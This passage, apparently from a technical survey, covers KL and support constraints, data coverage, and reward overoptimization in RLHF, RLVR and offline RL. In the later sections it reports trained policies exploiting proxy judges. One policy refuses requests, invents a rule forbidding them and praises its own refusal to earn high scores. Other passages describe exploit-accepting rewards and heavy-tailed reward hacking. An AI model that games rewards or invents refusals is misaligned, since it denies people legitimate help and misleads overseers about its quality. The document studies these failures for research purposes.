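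Huang and colleagues build this into direct preference optimization (DPO), an alternative to RLHF that has no separate reward model. DPO treats β ln(π/π_ref) as the policy's implied reward, and trains the policy on recorded pairs so that the preferred response has the higher implied reward. Their method, χPO, replaces ln(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + ln(π/π_ref), which amounts to penalizing both the chi-squared and the KL divergence. It also clips extreme values.

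The change greatly reduces how much the best policy can raise a response's probability. With rewards between 0 and R_max, the best policy can multiply that probability by up to exp(R_max/β) under a KL penalty, but only by up to 1 + R_max/β under χPO's combined penalty. At R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, those limits are about 485 million and 21. In the example above, the worthless behavior could rise from 0.01% of responses to at most 0.21% under the combined penalty.

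Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for χPO that depends on how well the data cover the one policy used for comparison, whereas the corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. They also construct a problem in which DPO's shortfall shrinks only as 1/ln n with n preference comparisons, whatever the value of β, while χPO's shrinks as 1/√n. However, the best β for χPO depends on how well the data cover the target policy, and a developer doesn't know how good that coverage is.

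The χPO experiment, on summarizing online posts, supports the narrower claim that the chi-squared term prevented a collapse under poor settings but barely improved on DPO's best result. With β = 0.05 and one pass through the data, χPO's summaries won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO's won 55.8%, a difference within the margin of error. With β = 0.005 and four passes, χPO's summaries won 51.6% and DPO's won 0.5%.

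A limit of 21 also holds back a rare behavior that really is better, because offline data contain too few examples to tell it apart from one that the reward model overrates. In this setting, any method that is safe against the reward model's worst mistakes must also miss some real improvements.

### Coverage near the reference model and coverage everywhere

DPO learns only from recorded responses, while online RLHF samples from the policy during training and applies the KL penalty to those samples. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that this difference affects how much the data must cover, even when both methods start from the same comparisons.

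Their counterexample has three possible responses, and the reference model never gives the third. Suppose DPO has learned the rewards of the other two almost perfectly, with each implied reward 0.01 too low. At β = 0.1, this error makes both probabilities about 10% too small. Probabilities must add up to one, so the missing 10% goes to the third response, which the data don't cover. The KL divergence is then infinite, even though the DPO loss includes β and the reference model and appears to control drift.

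Online RLHF would sample the third response and penalize it. Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores are bounded, so is the trained policy's divergence from the reference model. The best policy must do at least as well on the penalized objective as the reference model, whose penalty is zero. If scores lie between −R′ and R′, the best policy can raise the average score by at most 2R′, so its divergence can't exceed 2R′/β. RLHF therefore needs good coverage only for policies within that divergence of the reference model, while DPO needs it for every policy.

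A policy within the KL limit can still be very far from the reference model. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is 40 nats, which is enough for a policy to always display a behavior that the reference model displays with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Even a small average divergence can include a large change in one response. If a policy gives a response 10% of the time, a total divergence of 2 nats allows that response to be about 485 million times as common as it was in the reference model. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and assume, rather than derive from the KL penalty, that coverage within the limit is reasonably good. They conjecture that covering only the best policy wouldn't be enough for RLHF with a reverse KL penalty.

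They also tested a hybrid that trains on DPO's recorded pairs while penalizing the KL divergence on fresh samples. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the hybrid raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the divergence from 69 to 49 nats. It still did worse than online RLHF, so coverage may not fully explain the advantage of online training.

### The cost of finding a response that the base model rarely gives

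In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) study a learner that can query the true reward of any response it produces. They count the rewards it requests separately from the responses it must sample, and use the number of samples as a proxy for computing time.

The policies are linear softmax models. Each response has a list of d numbers, its features, and the policy multiplies the response's reference probability by exp(⟨θ, features⟩/β), where ⟨θ, features⟩ is the sum of the features weighted by θ. Training changes only the weights θ, which is roughly like training a network with every layer frozen except the last. The learner doesn't know the features or the reference probabilities in advance. In the less restrictive version of this setting, it can choose any weights, sample a response from the resulting policy and see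 that response's features. In the stricter version, it can sample only from the base model.

The coverage coefficient, C_cov, is the largest ratio between the best policy's probability for a response and the reference model's. "Best" here means best under the KL penalty, so C_cov depends on β. Foster and colleagues prove that unless the learner requests rewards for a sizable share of all possible responses, the number of samples it needs is at least on the order of

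min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)}

The proof uses an example with a single good response. The reference model almost always gives a null response, which earns 0, and very occasionally gives the good one, which earns 1. The good response's features point in a direction unknown to the learner, and all other responses have features of zero. Until the learner samples the good response, it has no information about that direction. It can guess weights, but the chance of guessing close enough falls exponentially with the number of features. Otherwise, it has to keep sampling until it gets the good response, which takes about C_cov attempts.

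The paper's informal statement of the bound uses exp(R_max/β), which is about 4.9 × 10⁸ when R_max = 1 and β = 0.05. The formal theorem uses exp(1/(2β)), which is about 22,000 at the same β, and the bound reaches that value only with thousands of features. The exponential growth as β shrinks matters more than the exact figure.

The exponential term appears because the KL penalty prevents any response's probability from growing by more than that factor, so C_cov can't exceed it. The table applies this to the one-in-a-billion behavior from the previous section, assuming that it earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0.

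| β | exp(1/β) | Share of the best policy's responses | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 7 in a billion | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 0.002% | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 33% | 327 million |
| 0.01 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | almost 100% | 1 billion |

At β = 0.5, the bound is only about seven samples. These will almost certainly not include the behavior, but missing it makes little difference, because even the target, the best policy under this penalty, would almost never display it. A strong penalty makes the target easy to reach because the target contains little new behavior. At β = 0.01, the behavior dominates the target, and finding it takes about a billion samples. No setting of β makes the behavior both common in the target and possible to find with few samples, at least when the learner has no other information to guide it.

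### Exploring deliberately

Ordinary online training explores passively: it samples from the current policy and relies on good responses turning up by chance. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can fail even when there are only two possible responses. In the paper's example, online DPO, which repeatedly samples pairs, gets them labeled and retrains, can stay well short of the best policy for ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds. This is about six rounds at β = 0.05 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01.

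Their alternative, XPO, adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of responses drawn from the reference model. This pushes the policy toward responses it has tried less often. XPO follows the principle of optimism, the opposite of offline pessimism, which says the learner should try an untested response if it might be very good. A mistake uses one label and teaches the learner something, whereas an offline learner never gets to correct its mistakes.

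The number of labels XPO needs depends on how well the best possible sampling distribution could cover the policies under consideration, not on the reference model's coverage. If there are only two possible responses, choosing between them with a fair coin covers every policy to within a factor of 2, even if the reference model gives one of them once in a billion attempts. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched other versions of DPO with significantly less preference data.

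XPO reduces the number of labels needed, but its training objective is hard to optimize. Foster and colleagues show that, under a standard conjecture about computational hardness, no method that explores only by sampling from policies in the linear softmax family can always keep both the number of labels and the computing time manageable. In their construction, nearly every choice of weights gives a policy that almost always produces a useless response, and finding a better choice is as hard as a known problem in logic.

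Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, avoids that obstacle by sampling many responses from the base model and requesting rewards only for those with sufficiently unfamiliar features. It then draws from the base model again and keeps or rejects each response according to its estimated reward. The number of reward requests no longer grows with C_cov, but the number of samples still does. Even after training, producing one response takes about C_cov draws from the base model, so the algorithm produces a search procedure rather than a model that gives the rare answer on its first attempt.

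This matters most when people supply the rewards, because their judgments are expensive. When a program can check answers at almost no cost, sampling is the main expense, and this kind of deliberate exploration saves much less.

### Exploring one token at a time

The search can take far less computation if the learner explores one token at a time. Foster and colleagues define a token-level coverage coefficient, which is the largest ratio of the best policy's probability for a next token to the reference model's. This coefficient can be 2 when C_cov for complete responses is 2^n, where n is the number of tokens in a response.

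The previous section described two one-in-a-billion behaviors, one built from thirty ordinary tokens and the other dependent on a single very unlikely one. If the best policy always displays the thirty-token behavior, its token-level coefficient is 2 and its response-level coefficient is about a billion. If it always displays the other behavior, both coefficients are about a billion. Token-level exploration could therefore make the thirty-token behavior easy to find, but would not help find the other.

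The learner does this by saving informative partial responses and continuing from them, so it doesn't have to get all thirty tokens right in one attempt. Foster and colleagues prove the number of samples then depends on the token-level coefficient, though their bounds on the other resources the learner uses become much worse. They assume the best policy is itself a linear softmax model at each token. This is a strong assumption because it means the features of a partial response already carry information about how well it can end.

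Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) reach a similar result in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, using a reward that checks each token as the model writes it. The number of checks needed then grows in proportion to the length of the answer, whereas it can grow exponentially when the reward checks only the final answer and the base model does no better than random guessing. For the ten-step solution in the first section, which the base model completes one time in ten billion, a check after each step would reduce the search to about a hundred single-step guesses.

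### Where the analogy breaks down

The offline theory fits RLHF with a fixed reward model. It fits RLVR much less well, because a program can score a response that nobody has seen before. If the program is right, a correct answer in an unfamiliar style gets full reward, and there is no statistical reason to doubt that reward. Pessimism then gives up good answers with no benefit. RLHF is closer to this case when people label new responses during training.

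A learner with a reliable checker can trust its rewards, but it is still limited in what it can find. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume a checker that is always right, and the number of checks still grows as 1/α, where α is the probability that the base model answers correctly. In their simulations, final-answer rewards did not improve the model on problems where this probability started near zero, while token-by-token rewards did.

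Experiments with real models show a similar pattern, although the threshold was much higher than the theory would suggest. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model that initially displayed the desired behavior about 3.5% of the time made little progress for 40 training steps, then learned it. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that initially displayed it about 0.5% of the time never learned it, even though one response in 200 isn't rare by the standards of the table above. The models also differed in size and generation, so their starting rates may not fully explain the result.

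Besides low starting rates, another danger is that training can make a good response rarer before it makes it common. In their 2026 analysis of resets, Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the base model gives the best response at least one time in six. Under a basic RL method, the probability of that response can fall to nearly zero while the average reward keeps rising, because methods like this increase the probability of common responses faster than that of rare ones. If the best response has a probability of 17% and earns 1, another has a probability of 70% and earns 0.9, and the rest earn nothing, the best response at first becomes less likely relative to the more common one.

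A KL penalty toward the base model doesn't prevent this collapse. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to get close to the maximum reward, and a weak penalty starts to raise the best response's probability again only after that probability has become tiny. In their analysis, a strong penalty toward a recent policy, with regular resets, prevents the collapse. This suggests that a penalty's effect on the path of training can matter as much as its effect on the final target.

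All of these results come from simplified models. The collapse theorem uses a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for each response, so learning about one response reveals nothing about another. The linear softmax proofs allow some generalization, but they assume fixed features, and fine-tuning a whole network changes its features. Foster and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning sometimes behaves as if the features were fixed, and they regard the extension to realistic networks as the most important open question. Their lower bound is also a worst case, in which the other responses carry no information about the good one. In practice, a failed proof may contain a useful lemma.

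Generalization can even let a policy find a response that is missing from its data. Song and colleagues give a linear example in which the best response never appears in the preference data, but the recorded responses cover all the features that determine its reward. DPO then raises the probability of the missing response but not of any recorded one. In this case the data must cover the relevant features, which can be far fewer than the possible responses. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites the coverage results as a reason to measure the structure of everything a base model can produce, as well as its first attempts.

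## Experiments comparing support constraints with distribution constraints

Researchers first compared the two kinds of constraint in robot control, where a policy learns from recorded movements. A distribution constraint, such as the commonly used KL penalty, limits how far the policy's probabilities may differ from those in the recorded data. A support constraint limits only which actions the policy may take. The choice between them has mattered less than advocates expected on standard control data, but it matters more when the recorded behavior is consistent in some situations and erratic in others.

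### The case for matching support

Kumar and colleagues proposed the threshold rule described earlier to address a problem in learning from a fixed record. A robot's task takes many steps, so the learner trains a critic, a network that estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s. The training target for each estimate is the immediate reward plus the critic's highest estimate for any action in the next state. If the action with that estimate never appears in the record, no data can correct the estimate, and choosing the highest one tends to select the action the critic overestimates most. The error then enters the target for the previous state and spreads back to earlier states.

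A standard algorithm trained on expert recordings of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, got negative returns while its critic predicted very large positive ones. Adding recordings didn't help.

Any rule that keeps the policy near recorded actions reduces this error. Kumar and colleagues objected that matching the recorded distribution also preserves its faults. For example, if the recorded policy acted almost at random, the learned policy will too, even when the data contain everything needed to do well. They illustrated this on a small grid where the recorded policy usually walks to the wrong corner. Unconstrained learning spread large errors from rarely visited squares to the rest of the grid. Keeping the learner close to the recorded policy kept the errors small but produced a poor route. Restricting only the support still contained most of the errors and allowed a much better route.

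The recorded policy's probabilities are unknown, so their algorithm, BEAR, uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which needs only samples, instead of applying the threshold directly. A function called a kernel scores how similar two actions are. MMD² is the average similarity within the learned policy's actions, plus the average within the recorded actions, minus twice the average between the two groups. With unlimited samples and the kernels BEAR uses, MMD is zero only when the two distributions match, so strictly it is a distribution constraint. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the case for treating it as a support constraint is largely empirical, and reports numerical instability on narrow datasets.

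MMD can also favor actions outside the support when the recorded actions fall into separate clusters, as *BRAC+* (2021) shows. Suppose drivers avoid an obstacle by steering to −1 or +1 equally often, never to 0. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, a policy that always steers to +1 has an MMD² of 0.43. A policy that always steers to 0, straight into the obstacle, has an MMD² of 0.35, so MMD penalizes it less.

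Kumar and colleagues report that BEAR matched or beat existing methods on random, mediocre and expert recordings. On mediocre recordings, it did better than BCQ, which stays closer to the recorded distribution. Given how MMD works, these results are weak evidence for support constraints themselves.

### Swapping the divergence

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put BEAR and competing methods into one framework so that they could change one component at a time, including the divergence. They compared MMD, KL and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. They partly trained a policy on each of four simulated robots, added different kinds and amounts of noise to get five policies per robot, and recorded a million steps from each. For every variant, they searched over six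 learning rates and five constraint strengths.

BEAR raises the weight on its MMD penalty whenever the policy exceeds a set limit. Wu, Tucker and Nachum found that with the recommended limit, the weight kept rising throughout training, which implies that the policy almost never satisfied the constraint. In practice, BEAR applied a heavy penalty rather than enforcing the limit. A fixed weight was simpler and worked slightly better.

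Many simple variants performed well once tuned. In *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022) read these results and later benchmark scores as suggesting that support constraints weren't needed on the usual data. They asked whether those data were too uniform to show a difference.

### When one penalty strength can't fit every state

Singh and colleagues give the example of driving. Nearly everyone stops at a red light, but people merge onto a highway in many ways, some of them bad. A good policy should stay close to the recorded driving at the light and depart from it when merging, which is hard to achieve with a penalty of a single strength.

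Singh and colleagues built a maze with narrow hallways and wide rooms. In the hallways, the policy that generated the data always moved toward the goal. In the rooms, it chose a direction leading away from the goal about 80% of the time. Two distribution-constrained methods, advantage-weighted regression (which is based on a KL constraint) and conservative Q-learning (CQL), got stuck in the rooms even after tuning. With weaker constraints, their policies hit the hallway walls instead. ReDS, which Singh and colleagues designed to approximate a support constraint, reached the goal 80% of the time.

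The odds formula from the earlier calculations shows how this can happen. Suppose the useful action in a room has a recorded probability of 5% and a true advantage of 1. Under a KL penalty, the best policy takes it more than half the time only if β is below 1/ln 19, or 0.34. Now suppose that in a hallway, a model fitted to the record gives a step into the wall a probability of 0.1%, and the critic wrongly gives that step an advantage of 3. The policy takes this step more than half the time unless β is above 3/ln 999, or 0.43, so no single β meets both conditions. A support constraint that excludes actions with a probability below 1% allows the useful action and rules out the step into the wall, however large the critic's error.

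CQL's constraint penalizes rare actions more heavily than KL does. It lowers the critic's estimate for an action by an amount proportional to π(a)/μ(a) − 1, where π(a) is the action's probability under the policy and μ(a) is its frequency in the dataset for that state. The average of π(a)/μ(a) − 1 over the policy's actions is the chi-squared divergence. This penalty is smaller for common actions, even bad ones, so ReDS trains an extra model to find actions that are common but bad and lowers the critic's estimates for those as well.

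Singh and colleagues measured how uneven a dataset is by training a policy with CQL and calculating its divergence from the recorded policy in each state. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of that divergence across states. The maze scores are for a simulated four-legged robot, and the other scores are success rates for a robot arm working from camera images.

| Task and data | Spread across states | CQL | ReDS |
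|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, noisy data | 18 | 55 | 73 |
| Medium maze, biased data | 9 | 73 | 74 |
| Large maze, noisy data | 18 | 42 | 53 |
| Large maze, biased data | 9 | 50 | 45 |
| Pick and place | 48.7 | 6.5 | 15.1 |
| Bin sorting, easy | 7.9 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Bin sorting, hard | 59.6 | 6.1 | 23.1 |

ReDS was clearly better wherever the spread was 18 or more, and no better on average where it was 9 or less. On the maze data in D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, the spread was only 2, which probably explains why earlier comparisons found so little difference. ReDS also beat CQL overall on ten Atari games with recordings from several policies.

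Singh and colleagues designed the uneven datasets to expose this weakness. They also chose each method's best checkpoint by running checkpoints in the real task, which an offline learner couldn't do. BEAR scored 0 on both large-maze datasets, so a method described as a support constraint may still fail on uneven data.

### Keeping the support and discarding the frequencies

Under a KL penalty, as the earlier calculations showed, equally good actions keep their recorded proportions. *The In-Sample Softmax for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) removes this dependence. Its target policy is

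π(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/β) if μ(a) > 0, and π(a) = 0 otherwise

where β now controls how strongly the policy favors high-value actions. Equally good actions therefore get equal probability, provided that they appear in the record.

The learner can calculate this from recorded actions alone, without a list of every supported action, by weighting each recorded action by the inverse of its probability μ(a). The sum of exp(Q(a)/β) over supported actions equals the average of exp(Q(a)/β)/μ(a) over recorded ones, because dividing by μ(a) cancels how often each action appears.

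In principle, this would let an unfamiliar method become as common as an equally rewarded familiar one. But the correction requires a sample of the unfamiliar method. A sample with a recorded probability of one in a billion gets a weight of a billion, so a single example can dominate the update. Underestimating μ(a) by a factor of ten makes the weight ten times too high.

In *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue that many methods described as support constraints still favor common actions within the support. SPOT, for example, does this by adding the logarithm of each action's probability under the recorded policy to the learned policy's objective. The researchers tested SPOT on a grid where one wrong step ends the attempt and the recorded policy takes the right step less often as it nears the goal. SPOT chose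 well while the right step was common but failed once it became rare.

Their method, OSC, applies a fixed penalty λ outside the support and none inside. Because the penalty changes suddenly at the boundary, accuracy there is important. They therefore estimated the recorded probabilities with a diffusion model, a generative network that can fit complicated distributions. With a less accurate estimator, OSC lost its advantage on many tasks.

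On nine D4RL datasets of simulated walking and running, OSC's scores totaled 818.2, compared with 773.0 for SPOT and 698.5 for CQL. On each dataset, random actions score about 0 and an expert scores 100. On six maze datasets, OSC totaled 374.3, slightly below the 378.6 for IQL, which learns only from recorded actions.

Gao and colleagues attribute the gains to the policy being free to avoid mediocre actions that are common in the data, but their scores only partly fit this explanation. OSC beat SPOT by a total of 24.6 points on the three datasets recorded from a mediocre policy. Its lead was only 4.7 points on the three that record a policy's earlier training, where the actions are also mediocre, and 15.9 on the three that include expert data, where common actions are often good. The better density model may account for some of the improvement, although OSC also beat SPOT when both used the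 diffusion model.

Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, place the constraint types on one scale. Their best policy can be written as

π(a) ∝ μ(a)^w · exp(Q(a)/β)

where the exponent w determines how much the recorded frequencies matter. At w = 0 this is the in-sample softmax, and at w = 1 it is the best policy under a KL penalty. When w is very large, the policy mostly imitates the most common action. For two equally good actions recorded 90% and 10% of the time, the policy takes the first 50% of the time at w = 0, 90% at w = 1 and 98.8% at w = 2.

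Their algorithm, ACPO, adjusts w during training to keep the policy's actions sufficiently probable, on average, under the recorded policy. Its scores on the same nine walking and running datasets totaled 802.7. On NeoRL2, seven smaller datasets that resemble industrial and medical control problems, its scores totaled 512.2, compared with 448.6 for the best earlier method tested.

The most direct comparison comes from the runs with fixed exponents, because every run trained the critic in the same way. On six datasets, letting the exponent w change worked better than fixing it at 0, at 1 or at a very large value. The exponent often rose early in training, when the critic was least reliable, and fell later. So the best constraint may depend on how reliable the value estimates are at that stage, and neither pure support matching nor a fixed KL penalty was best throughout.

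### Overconfident references and unreliable critics

Both kinds of constraint can fail if the reference policy is a poor model of normal behavior. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied robots that practice online under a KL penalty toward a policy fitted to a few expert demonstrations. The fitted policy was a neural network that predicted an average action and a variance for each state. The variance should be large in states far from the demonstrations, where the network has no data, but it shrank toward zero.

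For two Gaussian policies with averages μ₁ and μ₀ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀, where the subscript 0 marks the reference, the reverse KL is

ln(σ₀/σ₁) + [σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₀)²] / (2σ₀²) − ½

Suppose the two policies' average actions differ by 0.5 and the trained policy has a standard deviation of 0.1. The divergence is 12.5 nats if the reference's standard deviation, σ₀, is also 0.1, but about 1,297 nats if σ₀ is 0.01. The gradient also grows as 1/σ₀², which makes training unstable and pulls the robot toward arbitrary actions in the states where the reference is least reliable.

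Setting a minimum variance prevents the explosion, but the penalty still pulls the policy toward the bad guess. Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process as the reference, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. KL-penalized training then substantially outperformed earlier methods on walking and robot-hand tasks. Much of the apparent problem with the penalty therefore came from the reference. A support threshold based on the same overconfident network would do no better, since it would bar nearly every action except the bad guess.

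A support constraint also can't correct a critic that is wrong about permitted actions. In *LASER*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2026) trained simulated agents to reach a target on the far side of a wall, using only actions within the support. The policy collapsed onto a false peak in the critic's estimates, and the agents got stuck at the wall. Adding a reward for entropy, which keeps the policy's actions varied, improved the critic and got the agents around the wall.

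### A support constraint for RLHF

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. Their method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state. A token is supported if it is probable enough in the data used to train the reward model. They estimate this probability by having the reward model predict the next token in that data as well as score complete responses.

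BSPO changes the Bellman operator, the rule that updates the estimated value of each action from the value of what follows:

TQ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)] if a is supported, and Q_min otherwise

Here r is the immediate reward, γ discounts later rewards, s′ is the text after adding the token, a′ is the policy's next token, and Q_min is at or below the lowest value any real response could receive. An unsupported token gets Q_min even if the reward model would score the finished response highly. The rule doesn't change the values of a policy that uses only supported tokens, so it doesn't favor common supported tokens over rare ones. Dai and colleagues prove that the exact version of the method improves the policy until it reaches the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

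The theory counts a token as supported if its probability is above zero, which is true of every token in a softmax model. The experiments therefore used a probability threshold of 0.0001, according to the paper's appendix. Thresholds of 0.00001 and 0.000001 also worked, while 0.001 and 0.0000001 gave slower improvement. Unsupported tokens were assigned a value of −15.

The main tests used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, and smaller proxy models learned from its labels. The gold model was based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and trained on 57,000 preference pairs. It relabeled 30,000 examples to train proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The policy started as Alpaca-7B, a model tuned to follow instructions.

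Dai and colleagues then checked whether the support test identifies responses that a proxy can't evaluate. They paired each response from an ordinary PPO run with the starting model's response to the same prompt. The proxy agreed with the gold model about which was better in 75.91% of pairs when the PPO response contained only supported tokens, and in 58.10% when it contained an unsupported token. Guessing would give 50%. Two repeat runs had smaller gaps, with 71.56% against 62.25% and 74.81% against 59.01%. The averages over all three runs are 74.1% and 59.8%.

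Some of the gap may come from PPO's selection of responses that the proxy scored too highly, rather than from unfamiliar tokens. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, and by then PPO had already been selecting for these errors.

BSPO reached the highest gold reward with all three proxies, and its gold reward kept rising while most other methods' eventually fell. Dai and colleagues also tested KL penalties of several strengths and plotted gold reward against divergence from the starting model. Under the KL penalty, gold reward began to fall at a fairly small divergence, while BSPO's kept rising at larger ones. The same amount of divergence can thus be safe or harmful depending on which tokens it comes from. The published algorithm keeps a KL penalty alongside the support rule, since the two can work together.

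In a separate test, GPT-4o replaced the gold model as judge. After 158 training steps, BSPO's responses beat the starting model's 61.5% of the time, compared with 46.8% for plain PPO. That test didn't include a KL-penalized policy, so it doesn't compare the two constraints.

BSPO's boundary comes from the reward model's training data, not from the base model. BSPO would block a language that the base model often uses if the preference data never contain it. If the preference data include answers from a stronger model, BSPO may permit steps that its own base model would almost never take. BSPO therefore limits discovery to outputs that the reward model has some basis for scoring reliably.

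Like the token threshold in the earlier calculations, this boundary permits very rare sequences as long as each token is permitted, and the reward model's training data may contain nothing like them. Even on supported responses, the proxy disagreed with the gold model about a quarter of the time, which leaves errors the policy can exploit, as in the wall experiment.

### From robot control to text

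In robot control, OSC and ACPO have to estimate the recorded policy's probabilities, and they perform worse when the estimates are poor. A language model computes the exact probability of each token, so a threshold based on the base model needs no estimator. BSPO still needs one because its support comes from a dataset.

The compounding errors that motivated BEAR are also less of a concern in RLHF and RLVR, because the policy can finish a response and have it scored, and methods such as GRPO don't need a critic. The main remaining reason for a support constraint is an unreliable reward model, which applies to RLHF but not to RLVR with a reliable checker.

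The problem of uneven data probably carries over from the mazes to text. When a model copies a number, the next digit is nearly certain, but many words could begin a proof. A penalty strength β small enough to let the model change its approach to the proof may be too small to prevent a reward model's error from changing the digit. The maze experiments show that this can happen with a single penalty strength, but they don't show how often it matters in text.

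Discarding the reference frequencies is much riskier for text than for robot data. In a robot dataset, an action may be common only because a mediocre policy made the recordings. A language model's frequencies also reflect much of what it has learned about grammar and sense. Suppose 100 tokens pass the threshold at one position in a response, and the top ten have 90% of the probability. A policy that treated all 100 equally would choose from the other 90 tokens 90% of the time instead of 10%. The model would then have to relearn coherent writing from the reward. BSPO avoids this by starting from a fluent model and changing its probabilities only in response to the training signal.

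The control experiments also test a narrower kind of discovery than the one at issue in language models. In the mazes, the recorded data already contained the useful action, perhaps one time in twenty, and the constraint determined whether the policy could make it common. None of the offline methods could learn from an unrecorded action. OSC's developers also trained their policies further online, for a million steps in the mazes, while gradually weakening the constraint. The total score on the six mazes rose by 213 points, from 363.9 to 576.9. Without online training, replacing SPOT's constraint with OSC's had raised the total on the same mazes by about 15 points.

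## Experiments in which bad behavior is found close to the reference model

A KL penalty protects against a flawed reward only if the bad behavior lies farther from the reference model than the penalty lets the policy go. Researchers have measured in detail how quality tends to fall as a policy drifts, but some policies have learned exploits within 10 nats of the reference model, the distance that Ziegler and colleagues allowed in one of their storytelling tasks.

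### True reward against distance

Dai and colleagues tested BSPO with a gold-and-proxy design from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Gao and colleagues needed more judgments of quality than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" model in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 against each proxy, by PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked both the gold and proxy scores.

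The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

RL: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. On the fitted curves, all the improvement is gone at four times the divergence at the peak for best-of-n, and about 7.4 times for RL. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger proxies and more labels both reduced the damage.

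Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score at any given divergence stayed the same. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, as stopping the run early would have done. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty limits how far a policy diverges from the reference model but doesn't improve its responses at a given divergence.

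RL also diverged far more from the reference model than best-of-n did, both when improving the gold score and when damaging it. A divergence that is safe with one method may therefore be harmful with another. Gao and colleagues add that a very small, well-targeted change could substantially alter a policy's behavior with little KL divergence.

### What later measurements added

The same curve fits methods such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score and reports that the curve has half the error of a simple quadratic fit.

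Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With a budget of K nats and M comparisons, the average gain in true quality is at most

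σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more drift can't buy any more real improvement. Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the best achievable gold score grew roughly as the formula predicts. Multiplying the data by 500 adds only ln 500, or 6.2 nats, to the useful budget.

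Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from the reference model and didn't train any policies. They used at most 8,192 responses per prompt, so their results can't show what RL might find outside that sample.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained smaller judges on scores from a gold judge, the 120-billion-parameter model gpt-oss-120b, and then used the smaller judges to supply the reward for training policies. When these judges gave a score without reasoning first, every policy ended up exploiting them. Most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while the gold judge's scores fell. A larger judge delayed the decline, and a KL penalty did not prevent it.

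Liu and colleagues read the responses of one policy and found that it earned high scores from the gold judge by refusing requests, inventing a rule that forbade them and then praising its own refusal. The policy had been trained against a judge that had learned to reason from the gold judge's own reasoning. Some judges of this kind had seemed to solve the problem, since the gold judge's scores rose too. The policy was trained without a KL penalty, so the result doesn't show how close this behavior was to the starting model. It does show that gold scores can be wrong and that curves based on them may understate the harm.

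A strong penalty can also preserve bad behavior that training would have removed. One setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) uses a reward that accepts some exploits as well as correct answers. Training in this setting made exploits rarer than in the base model, but raising the penalty weight β to 0.3 canceled that improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. This follows from the formula for the best policy under the penalty, which keeps equally rewarded responses in the same proportions as in the base model.

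### When a tiny drift buys unlimited reward

The bound of Aouad and colleagues assumes that extremely high scores are extremely rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the case where this assumption fails. They treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than e^(−sx) for every positive s.

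With a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can earn as much average reward as it likes at almost no KL divergence. It behaves like the reference model nearly all the time and occasionally produces a response with an enormous score. Choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of scoring above it to c/t. Those responses then contribute at least c to the average reward, however high t is. The divergence is approximately

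(c/t) · ln[(c/t) / q]

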